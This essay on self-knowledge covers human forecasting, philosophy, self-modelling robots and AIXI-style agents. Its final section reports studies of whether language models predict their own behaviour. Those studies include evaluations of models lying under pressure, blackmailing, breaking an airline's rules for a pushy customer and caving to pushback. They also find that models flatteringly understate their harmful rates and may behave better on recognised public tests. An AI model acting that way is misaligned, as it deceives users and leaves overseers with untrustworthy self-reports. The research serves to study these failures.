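So these people were poor at predicting their own behaviour, and those whom the coin swayed seem to have chosen better when it told them to change. But poor self-knowledge may not be what had held them back. Someone might stay in a bad relationship because they don't foresee how quickly they would recover from a breakup, which would be an error in their self-model. Or they might know that they would be happier single but put off an unpleasant conversation. People might also be wrong about something other than themselves, such as how easy it is to find a job. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare people's forecasts of how they would feel after each choice with how they actually felt.

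The coin toss also used no information about the people who followed it, so if it improved their lives, it did so without improving their self-knowledge. A rule such as "if you can't decide, make the change" might have done the same. Ruth should be careful with that rule, because six months after the toss, a person who had gone back to school would have learned little about whether they would finish or how they would like the career that followed.

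A direct test would randomly assign self-knowledge rather than the choice itself. Researchers could recruit people who have been offered places on long training courses, tell half of them how often applicants with similar records had finished, and follow everyone for years. If the information changed one decision in ten, and each change made the person half a standard deviation happier, the groups' average happiness would differ by only 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 12,000 people. A smaller trial could still test whether the information improved people's forecasts and changed their choices.

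### What self-knowledge is worth

Some philosophers think self-knowledge matters even if it doesn't make people happier. In the draft chapter *The Value of Self-Knowledge*, Cassam calls such accounts "high road" explanations, because they appeal to ideals such as authenticity (being true to oneself) or having a life whose parts fit together. Cassam prefers the "low road" explanation that self-knowledge is valuable because it tends to make life go better. For example, a coward who is thinking of joining the army will save himself a lot of misery if he realises he is one.

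Cassam's main argument against the high road is that people can live up to these ideals without knowing themselves. In his example, Woody, a fastidious teenager, drops popcorn on the cinema floor to fit in with his friends, although it makes him cringe. To be authentic, he only has to stop pretending, which he can do without knowing that he is fastidious.

Self-knowledge might even make some choices less authentic. Cassam discusses an example from the philosophers Simon Feldman and Allan Hazlett, in which Sam wonders whether to visit Grace, with whom he has had an affair. In one version he examines his feelings, concludes that he loves her and goes, and in the other he goes without examining them. Feldman and Hazlett find the second Sam more authentic, because he is thinking about Grace rather than himself. Cassam replies that love is a special case. If Sam were wondering whether to leave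 philosophy for banking, deciding on the spur of the moment wouldn't make the choice any more authentic.

Self-knowledge can make it easier to live by one's values, which is the only part of the high-road argument that remains. A person tempted to cheat on their taxes may resist by thinking "I don't do that sort of thing". But Cassam notes that the same thought can be self-important and stop people from changing. Minsky's would-be house buyer, who dismisses thrift as "not the sort of person I am", may be making that mistake.

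Cassam also denies that self-knowledge is valuable for its own sake, because it makes sense to ask what self-knowledge is good for but not what well-being is good for. This doesn't seem to follow, since people can sensibly ask what friendship is good for, and may answer that it makes them happy, while also valuing it for itself. If two fathers both die content, believing they were kind to their children, but only one of them was, many people would rather be the one who was right. But this might only show that they would rather have been kind. A better test would compare two unkind fathers, only one of whom knew he was unkind, and it is much less clear which of them had the better life.

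The low road has difficulties too, because a false belief can be useful. Oxford University Press describes an experiment in which people who were afraid of snakes heard the steady heartbeat of someone who wasn't afraid, and thought it was their own. They concluded that they weren't very frightened, and became less so. This worked because believing they were calmer helped to make them calmer. Cassam's coward can't count on the same effect, because he could wrongly believe he is brave and still be terrified in battle.

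Self-knowledge can also take more time or effort to get than it is worth. Suppose Ruth can't tell whether her school record or her dropped evening courses are the better guide, so she thinks it equally likely that her chance of finishing is 70 or 30 per cent. Starting is worth +52 in the first case and −12 in the second, or +20 on average. If she could find out first, she would start only in the first case, for an average of +26, so finding out is worth 6. That would justify a frank talk with an old classmate, but it might not justify a year's delay. If the two possibilities were 70 and 40 per cent, both above her threshold of 37.5, she would start either way, so finding out would be worth nothing.

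This calculation leaves out how it feels to learn the answer. The Max Planck Society's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* notes that becoming very aware of being impulsive or unreliable can distress people, and that some avoid such information. Cassam accepts that mild illusions can be good for people, but thinks self-knowledge usually benefits them more, because they can act on what they learn. Someone who discovers that colleagues ignore them for being unassertive can take an assertiveness course. The discovery hurts, and it may leave them worse off if they do nothing about it.

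### Knowing oneself too well

In *Know thyself is not just silly advice, it's actively dangerous*, the philosopher Bence Nanay (2017) rejects the advice altogether, objecting that it relies on an unrealistic picture of the self and of how people make decisions. One danger is that a description of oneself can go out of date. If Ruth correctly decided at twenty-two that she wasn't academic, she might turn down medical school at thirty because of something that was no longer true.

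In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky warned of a different danger, that people who fully understood how their minds worked might use the knowledge to wreck themselves. Pleasure normally rewards people for achieving something, and boredom stops them from repeating the same activity for ever. Someone who could control these systems directly could feel the pleasure of success without succeeding, and would have little reason to do anything else. Minsky thought people's attraction to drugs showed how readily they would take such risks.

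Minsky was even more worried about people changing their ideals. Someone who changes their mind about a job can change it back if the job turns out badly, because they still have the standards they used to judge it. But if they change those standards, they may have no way to tell that they made a mistake. Minsky suspected that this is why people find it so hard to see what is happening in their own minds, and even harder to change their deepest ideals. He offered no evidence that the mind evolved to be hard to observe for this reason, and it may be hard to observe simply because it is complicated.

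The danger Minsky describes comes more from control over the brain's reward system than from self-knowledge. An addict can take a drug that acts on that system without understanding it. Ruth could learn that she gives up when nobody is waiting for her to finish, and ask a friend to study with her, without gaining the ability to enjoy failing her exams.

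## Machines designed to model themselves

Engineers decide what a machine's self-model contains, so they can read and correct it, which nobody can do with Ruth's. Some have built robots that predict how their own bodies will move. Others have designed agents, so far mostly in theory, that predict their own choices.

### Robots that learn their own bodies

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built the walking robot that Metzinger cited for its unconscious self-model, and described it in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006). It had four legs, eight motorised joints, and sensors for joint angles and body tilt. The engineers gave it a list of its parts but no information about how they fitted together.

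The robot worked this out in a cycle. It made a movement and recorded the sensor readings. Its software then built a set of candidate models, which were simulated bodies with the parts joined in different ways, and adjusted them until they roughly reproduced the readings. Next, the robot searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, made that movement, and used the new readings to improve the models.

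Suppose three candidate models predict that lifting a front leg will tilt the body by 10, 11 and 10 degrees, and that swinging both back legs will tilt it by 2, 15 and 30. Lifting the front leg would barely distinguish them, so the robot swings its back legs. If the body tilts by 14 degrees, the model that predicted 15 is probably the most accurate.

After 16 movements, the robot used its best model to search in simulation for a way to walk forwards, then tried the result with its real legs. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the readings stopped matching the model. The robot then repeated the cycle, arrived at a model with a shorter leg and found a new gait to suit it. It discovered the correct layout of its body more often when it chose movements whose outcomes its candidate models disagreed about than when it chose movements at random.

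Ruth could choose her own tests in the same way. Her flattering picture of herself from school and her gloomy one from the evening courses both predict that she would finish a compulsory course at the hospital, so she would learn little from finishing one. The two pictures give different predictions for a course that nobody is waiting for her to finish, so she should try one of those.

Later robots learned about themselves through cameras. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2022), Boyuan Chen and colleagues let a robot arm move at random while five cameras recorded it. They trained a neural network to predict, from the angles of the joints, whether the arm's body occupies a given point in space. The network is a model by Minsky's definition, since it is used only to answer questions about the arm. The arm used the network's predictions to reach for targets without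 hitting obstacles.

Yuhang Hu, Chen and Lipson (2025) put the camera on the robot itself. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, a legged robot learned from this moving view how each command would shift its body, and used what it learned to walk and turn. In the same year, Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson published *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, in which robots learned their own shape and movement from short videos of themselves.

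These are real self-models, and experimenters can check them by measurement, but they represent only the robot's body. The engineers decided that the robot should walk forwards, and the model predicts where its legs will end up if it moves them in a certain way. It doesn't predict whether the robot will move them, or whether it will still be walking in an hour. Dan also has a fairly accurate model of his body. He knows that his legs can carry him to the gym, but he is wrong about whether he will go.

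Jiang and Luo (2024), in *Implementing Self Models Through Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, propose a self-model closer to a life story. They start from an existing agent design in which one module predicts the results of possible actions, another scores how bad those results would be, and a third looks for the actions with the lowest score. They would add a memory of past episodes, each recording the situation, the prediction, the actions and the score. The agent would sort these episodes into categories, match each new situation to a category, and use that category's memories, especially recent ones, to predict and act.

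Jiang and Luo report no tests of the design. They aim to make an agent behave consistently, which is different from making it know itself. An agent that copies its past choices would become easier to predict even if those choices were poor.

### AIXI and its self-predicting relative

AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has no model of its own future choices. This makes it a useful starting point for seeing what such a model can do. At each step, AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about how its environment works and gives shorter programs more weight, so a 10-bit program starts with four times the weight of a 12-bit one. It drops the programs that its observations contradict and uses the rest to plan. It considers every sequence of acts and observations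 and takes the act that leads to the most reward on average, assuming that it will choose the best act at every later step.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out what every possible program would do. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) describes AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs to approximate. Even in a known environment, the number of sequences AIXI must consider grows exponentially with how far ahead it plans. With two possible acts and two possible observations at each step, there are about a million sequences for ten steps.

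Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replace most of this planning with a self-model. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a second set of hypotheses, which concern its own policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses acts. It values an act a by

Q(a) = Σ ω(π) × w(E) × Q(a; π, E)

and takes the act with the highest Q. Here ω(π) is the probability that the agent follows policy π, and w(E) is the probability that it is in environment E. Q(a; π, E) is the reward it can expect in E if it does a now and follows π from then on. The sum runs over all pairs of a policy and an environment. After each act, the agent raises the weight of the policies that predicted the act and lowers the weight of the others.

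In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) suggest that this arguably also describes human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following. It also fits the distinction Levi drew for people, because the agent predicts its later acts but simply chooses its present one.

### A two-step example

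Suppose such an agent faces a version of Ruth's choice. At the first step it can start a project or decline it. If it starts, it can carry on or quit at the second step. Starting and carrying on is worth 100, starting and quitting is worth −60, and declining is worth 0. The agent knows all this and is uncertain only about its own policy. It gives a weight of 0.25 to a "persister" policy, which carries on 90 per cent of the time, and 0.75 to a "quitter" policy, which carries on 10 per cent of the time.

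The agent estimates its chance of carrying on as 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. The expected value of starting is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12, so it declines. This is the decision rule pB − (1 − p)L, with p taken from the agent's self-model. AIXI would start, because it assumes that it will make the best choice at the second step and so gives starting a value of 100.

In this case AIXI is right. If Self-AIXI had started, it would have compared 100 with −60 at the second step and carried on. It has no present bias and doesn't get tired, so its pessimistic prediction about itself is false. The people in Chakraborty and Kendall's experiment, who invested less because they seemed to expect mistakes they wouldn't make, may have made the same error.

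Self-AIXI can correct its self-model by observing its own actions. Suppose it first starts some small projects with little to lose and carries on with them. The persister was nine times as likely as the quitter to do this, so each project it carries on with multiplies the odds of persister over quitter by nine.

| Times it has carried on | Weight on "persister" | Predicted chance of carrying on | Value of starting the large project |
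|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | −12 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | +52 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.87 | +79 |

A self-model can stand in for planning many steps ahead. The agent looks only one step ahead when it acts, but this makes its action a little better than its self-model predicted. The self-model then learns to predict the better actions, so the next round of planning starts from a better forecast. An agent that has learned to predict the results of one step of planning, and plans one step on top of that, behaves as if it had planned two steps.

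Some of the best game-playing programs already work somewhat like this. Google DeepMind's MuZero searches through possible moves and trains a network to predict which move the search will select. The network then guides later searches. Catt and colleagues also built simple working approximations of both agents and tested them in five environments. The self-predicting agent did better in three and equally well in the other two.

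### When the self-model is wrong

The agent in the example was lucky to be offered some small projects. If it had been offered only large ones, it would have declined them all and never reached a second step. It would have learned nothing about whether it carries on with what it starts, and its estimate would have stayed at 0.3.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but their proof rules out traps of this kind by assuming, roughly, that the agent doesn't underestimate the value of acts it avoids by much more than the value of acts it takes. They conjectured that this holds except in exotic cases. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call the assumption unjustified and propose making the agent choose at random a small fraction of the time. It will then sometimes start a large project by chance, see itself carry on, and correct its self-model.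 They prove that with this change Self-AIXI comes close to the best possible performance in the long run. It can't fully reach that level because it never stops acting at random.

The repair suits an agent that can try things again. For Ruth, it would mean occasionally starting six years of medical school on the roll of a die. The guarantee doesn't count such losses because it compares the agent's future with the best future still open to it, so an agent that has ruined its prospects can meet the standard by making the best of what remains. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents meeting the strictest standards of this type are certain to die eventually.

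Kim and Lee's main proposal goes further and drops both the model of the environment and the model of the policy. Their agent, AIQI, learns directly how much reward tends to follow each act, given what has happened so far. Its performance also approaches the best possible, provided it learns from its own behaviour. If it learns from another agent's record, it comes to prefer the acts that worked best given how that agent went on to behave. If it had only the records of quitters, AIQI would learn to decline large projects, even if it would have finished them. Ruth faces the same comparison-group problem when she looks up completion rates.

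### Putting the agent inside its own model

Another flaw in the table above is that the agent's forecast can't rise above 0.9, however often it carries on, because neither policy it considers carries on every time. To predict itself correctly, the agent must have its actual policy among its hypotheses. Theorists call this the grain-of-truth condition, and Catt and colleagues assumed it without showing how to meet it.

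Adding the missing policy to the list isn't enough, because the agent works out its acts from its hypotheses. A new hypothesis can change how it acts, and its policy may then be missing again. Minsky's point that a machine can contain its own description doesn't remove this difficulty, because the machine still has to predict the result of running that description.

Reflective oracles avoid this problem. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. A reflective oracle takes a program and a number q, and answers whether the program will output 1 with a probability above q. The program may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below q. If the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random.

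The random answers make this possible. Consider a contrary program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either firm answer would be wrong. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case in which the oracle may toss a coin. Like the contrary person who couldn't predict their own behaviour, this program would have no fixed point without the random answers, which create one at 0.5.

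With such an oracle, an agent can be one of the things it has hypotheses about. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues used this to satisfy the grain-of-truth condition for Self-AIXI. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) did the same independently in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and also constructed an alternative to the oracle. An ordinary program can approximate some reflective oracles, in that its guesses eventually settle on the right values, although nobody can tell when they have settled. These results prove that accurate self-prediction is consistent, but they don't give engineers a practical method, because the agents still need unlimited computing power.

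### One model for the self and the world

Even with an oracle, Self-AIXI keeps its hypotheses about itself separate from its hypotheses about the world. Catt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people could inspect the self-model on its own. But the agent then cannot represent itself as part of the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares the original AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game.

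The obvious remedy is to use a single predictor for the whole sequence of acts, observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They studied its predictor in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They proved that for some infinite sequences of choices, the predictor never fully learns this rule and repeatedly gives the correct reward a probability clearly below 1.

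AIXI's own predictor avoids this problem because it weights hypotheses only by how well they predict observations and rewards. The joint predictor also weights them by how well they predict the agent's actions, so a hypothesis with the right rule about rewards can lose weight because it predicts those actions badly.

The result is narrow because the proof relies on sequences that no program could produce, picked specifically to defeat the predictor. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would fail in practice. They also found a partial repair. The predictor normally reserves some probability for the sequence stopping, and the repair scales up the other probabilities so that they add to 1. For example, if the predictor assigns probability 0.45 to the correct reward, 0.05 to the wrong one and 0.5 to stopping, the first two become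 0.9 and 0.1. With this correction, the predictor eventually learns any environment that follows fixed rules without chance, whatever the agent does. Whether it also learns environments that involve chance is an open problem.

### Cooperating with a copy

Meulemans and colleagues also use a single model for the agent and its surroundings. Each hypothesis that their "embedded Bayesian agents" consider describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. This lets an agent learn something from its own actions about which universe it is in, including what the other agents there are like.

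This matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. The two choose at the same time and can't communicate. The table shows the agent's reward.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

If the agent treats the copy's choice as fixed, defecting earns it 1 more whatever the copy does. The copy reasons identically, so both defect and each gets 1. But an agent that knows it is facing a copy can treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's. If it cooperates, the copy will too, and each gets 2.

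The agent may instead be unsure whether the other player is a copy. It gains 1 by cooperating with a copy and loses 1 by cooperating with an unrelated player, so it should cooperate if it thinks a copy is more likely than not. Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated version in which two identical agents don't know they are identical. Both agents care only about the present round, so neither is trying to build trust or avoid revenge.

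Suppose each agent starts with a 20 per cent belief that the other is a copy, and both defect in the first round. A copy was certain to make the same choice, while an unrelated player had, say, a 50 per cent chance of doing so. The odds of a copy therefore double from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises each agent's belief to 33 per cent. If both defect again in the next two rounds, and an unrelated player's chance of matching is 60 per cent in the second and 67 per cent in the third, the belief rises to 45 and then 56 per cent. The three matching defections give both agents enough evidence to cooperate from the fourth round on.

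The outcome depends heavily on how strongly the agents initially believe that they are identical. If they begin at 10 per cent, and an unrelated player has a 20 per cent chance of defecting for ever, their belief levels off at about 36 per cent and they never cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue for starting high, because a preference for simple hypotheses favours a universe with two identical agents, which takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

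Causal decision theorists would object that the agent shouldn't cooperate even with a copy of itself, because its choice has no effect on the other player. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view, which judges an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. They do so partly because current AI models learn correlations and can't easily distinguish them from causes. Whichever view is right, the agent could also be exploited. A player that imitated it for three rounds and then defected would get 3 and leave the agent with nothing.

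Ainslie's dieter also reasons evidentially, since she refuses one piece of chocolate because eating it would be evidence about her later choices. Self-AIXI's formula leaves this out, because its weights ω(π) depend on what the agent has already done, and the act it is considering doesn't change them. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out that one way of defining its values makes Self-AIXI a causal decision theorist for a single step. It would learn from a lapse afterwards, but what it would learn wouldn't give it a reason to resist beforehand.

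### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that models the choice it is currently making faces a stranger risk. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe it in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which covers the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about. In their example, an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it keeps the one it takes. The agent is a program that knows its own code, and it looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds such a proof with x larger than y, and otherwise it takes the ten.

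It seems this agent must take the ten. But let S be the statement "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because in standard logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the ten.
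3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can establish this much by examining its own code.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.
5. S therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough can find it and take the five.

The agent's statements are all true and its logic is valid. Its prediction that it will take the five is a fixed point, since the prediction leads to the act that makes it true. The agent's mistake is to use "if I take the ten I get $0" to judge what would happen if it took the ten, because that statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten.

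One repair is to add a rule that if the agent ever proves it won't take an action, it must take that action at once. If the agent's logic is sound, no such proof can exist, because the agent would immediately make its conclusion false. A proof of S would let the agent prove that it won't take the ten, so S can't have a proof either. The rule works for an ideal agent with unlimited time to search, but an agent with limited time might find the proof of S before it finds the proof that triggers the rule.

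Another repair is to replace proof with probability and never let the agent become certain of its act. Meulemans and colleagues require this of their agents and call it a "grain of uncertainty". If every act has some chance of happening, the agent can always estimate what would probably follow from it, but the estimate may not be sensible. Suppose the agent gives itself a 0.1 per cent chance of taking the ten. It assumes it would do so only if its circuits failed, and that it would then probably drop the money. It therefore expects less from the ten than from the five, takes the five, and never finds out that it was wrong about the ten.

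Random exploration, as in Kim and Lee's repair, would make the agent occasionally take the ten and learn that it gets $10. This works for banknotes, which are worth the same whatever the reason for taking them. It is less reliable when the result depends on why one acted. Someone who enters medical school because of a coin toss may study less than someone who chose to go, so Ruth couldn't learn her own chance of finishing by watching people who entered because of a coin toss.

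AIXI and Self-AIXI avoid the five-and-ten problem because they don't try to predict the act they are about to take. They feed each possible act into a model of the environment, as if from outside, and compare the results, so they would take the ten. But an agent that treats its choice as coming from outside the world can't use that choice as evidence about what a copy will do, so it would defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

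## What language models know about how they will behave

Self-AIXI predicts its own actions because its designers gave it a component for doing so. Nobody designed such a component for language models, but they answer fluently when asked what they would do. Many reply, for example, that they would never abandon a correct answer just because a user insisted it was wrong. Researchers can check this by putting the same model in that position hundreds of times and counting how often it gives in.

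As with Nisbett and Wilson's readers, a model's accurate prediction of its own behavior isn't enough to show privileged access. Researchers therefore measure how often the model does something, ask it to predict that rate, and ask the same question of a predictor with no special access, such as another model that has seen the first one's record.

### Predicting a single reply

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind on models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. In a typical question, they gave a model the start of a sentence and asked what the second character of its continuation would be. In another, they asked whether it would pick the option that made more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

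Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same examples. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own replies correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's replies correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on its own replies, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o's. Each model predicted its own replies better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

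In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from another company's model. The training examples contained no questions about GPT-4o. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself by internally working out the reply it would give, then reading off the second character. This would explain why the models failed on longer replies, where they couldn't predict how long a reply would be or what they would call the main character of a story. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent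 of the time.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) describes another early positive result. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models could then state that their code was insecure. However, the researchers were asking about a habit they had just trained into the models.

Song and colleagues object that a model may predict itself well only because no other model is as similar to it. GPT-4o and Llama learned from different data and work differently, so each could be bad at predicting the other even if neither can introspect. To test this, they gave 21 open models pairs of slightly different sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence, then asked the model which sentence was better English.

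Across all the pairs, the similarity between two models explained how well one's stated preferences matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing. A model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of very different models. But some of the 21 models shared a design and were trained from different random starting points, and the preferences of one matched the probabilities of another about as well as its own.

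This is a stricter test than privileged access requires. An observer of Ruth has only her behavioural record, whereas a sibling model has nearly the same machinery as the model it predicts. Even if an identical twin could predict Ruth by imagining herself in Ruth's place, Ruth might still learn something by looking inward. Song and colleagues' models also had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models did badly without it. The two studies are therefore compatible, but to answer the objection to the earlier one, someone would have to train a sibling of Llama on Llama's record and see whether Llama still predicted itself better.

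### Predicting a habit

Ruth is asking what she will tend to do over six years, which is harder to simulate than one reply. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether language models can answer questions of this kind, using nine evaluations of behaviour. These included demographic bias in decisions about loans and parole, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules for a pushy customer, and blackmail. They tested nine models but counted them as twelve, because they ran three both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

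Each evaluation covers a range of conditions. In the evaluation on giving in to pushback, the conditions are academic subjects, and the rate for each subject is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. The model predicts these rates, and Blandfort and Pawar correlate its predictions with the measured rates. The correlation measures how well the model distinguishes subjects where it gives in more often from those where it gives in less often, and ignores whether its predictions are too high or too low overall. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give in on any subject, which counts as a score of zero.

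Even a perfect predictor can't reach a correlation of 1, because chance affects the measured rates. A model that truly gives in 30 per cent of the time could easily give in on 20 or 40 per cent of a sample of 20 questions. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor would get, for each model on each evaluation. They left out cases where the ceiling was below about 0.71, because chance would account for more than half of the variation in those rates.

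They also had to check that there was anything about the individual model to know. If all models find chemistry harder than history, a model can predict its own results without knowing anything about itself. The share of a model's behaviour that is specific to it is at most

1 − (r / c)²

where c is the noise ceiling and r is the correlation between its measured rates and the average of other models' rates. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 56 per cent. The estimates ranged from 4 per cent for knowledge of academic subjects to about 97 per cent for following the airline's rules. So a model that fails to predict itself on the airline task is missing something real.

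The table shows the main results, as average correlations with the measured behaviour of the model in question.

| What the question supplies | The model's answer about itself | Its answer about capable AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When the models had only a description, their forecasts of their own behavior were almost useless. Seeing the exact items helped, but the models did no worse when asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be due to chance.

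The 0.35 is less damaging than it looks because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes noise. In a fairer comparison that scored each model's answers separately, the answers correlated 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so the models had almost no advantage in predicting themselves.

Seeing a record of their past behaviour helped models predict themselves, but the same record helped another model at least as much. Models that saw their own measured rates in other conditions reached 0.19, while a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same records. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which correlated 0.53 with the target model's behaviour and didn't require asking the target anything. Similarly, a base rate would serve Ruth better than her own confidence.

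One result is consistent with a little self-knowledge. After controlling for the average behaviour of other models, the forecasts made with the exact items still correlated with the target's behaviour at 0.12, which probably isn't due to chance alone. Some of that correlation could come from reading the items well, which any model might do.

Stronger models weren't clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro than for smaller models. The uncertainty range runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. The stronger models did seem somewhat better at predicting how AI systems in general behave, which is useful but isn't self-knowledge.

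### How the question flatters the model

Models clearly gave more favourable predictions when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate as 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rate as higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, but it extends a prediction they had registered beforehand, that self-reports would understate harmful behaviour.

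Epley and Dunning's students flattered themselves in much the same way when they predicted their own generosity.

The two questions may also elicit different kinds of answer. In a comparison of wordings, 72 per cent of the models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, against 49 per cent of their answers about a typical agent. A model asked "would you?" tends to state a policy, such as that it would not give in, whereas a model asked about 100 agents estimates a frequency. This resembles Hieronymi's distinction between decision and prediction. An answer of "I would not" is a poor forecast of the model's behaviour if the model has only stated what it ought to do.

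A model might instead know its true rate and conceal it. Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey method that lets people answer without admitting to any specific behaviour. The model reads a list of behaviours and reports only how many it would engage in. Researchers can then estimate its answer on a sensitive item by comparing totals for lists with and without that item. The method didn't improve the forecasts of the six smaller models on the four evaluations they tried. This makes concealment less likely to be the full explanation, though they couldn't rule it out.

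The study has other limits. Its evaluations are public, so a model might recognise one and behave better. Some of the strongest models never misbehaved in the longer tasks, which left no variation to predict. The models also saw only the opening situation in those tasks, so they had to forecast a whole conversation from it. The failure on single questions is stronger evidence, because the models saw everything that defined the test.

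Someone deciding whether to rely on a model would do better to ask it what a capable AI agent would do in the situation than what it would do itself. The two answers are about equally accurate, but the one about a capable agent is less flattering. Measuring how a similar model behaves is better than asking either question.

### Training a model on its own record

If models don't know their habits, developers could try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four open models, using each model's bias towards saying yes. They measured how much more often it endorsed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This bias differs a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI helps little in predicting it. Blandfort and Pawar then trained each model on examples that showed a few questions and asked how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer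 with "yes".

The training worked, but it also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. Suppose a model answers yes to 60 of every 100 questions of some kind and learns to predict 60. If the training makes it answer yes to only 50, its prediction is 10 too high. The researchers could train the original model again with 50 as the right answer, but that might make it answer yes to 55.

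This is the fixed-point problem that Ruth faced when her confidence affected her studying. If training on a rate of x always produces a rate of 80 − 0.5x, as in these figures, further rounds of training would settle at about 53, the only rate a model could learn and still describe itself correctly.

Blandfort and Pawar ran one round. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with its behaviour on 40 kinds of question that weren't used in training.

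| Model | Before training | After, with its new behaviour | After, with its old behaviour | Change in the yes-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, so it came close to a fixed point in one round. Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama's predictions also partly describe its old behaviour, but they matched its new behaviour better, even though Llama's behaviour changed most. High accuracy against the old behaviour may not hold for the new behaviour, so a developer has to measure the behaviour again after training.

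The gains were also narrow. On the test of demographic bias, all four models' self-reports improved, but for three of them the average of other models also became a better predictor. Training had made these three more typical, and so easier for anyone to predict. Some improvement remained after allowing for this, but self-reports did not improve consistently on the tests of knowledge or of giving in to pushback.

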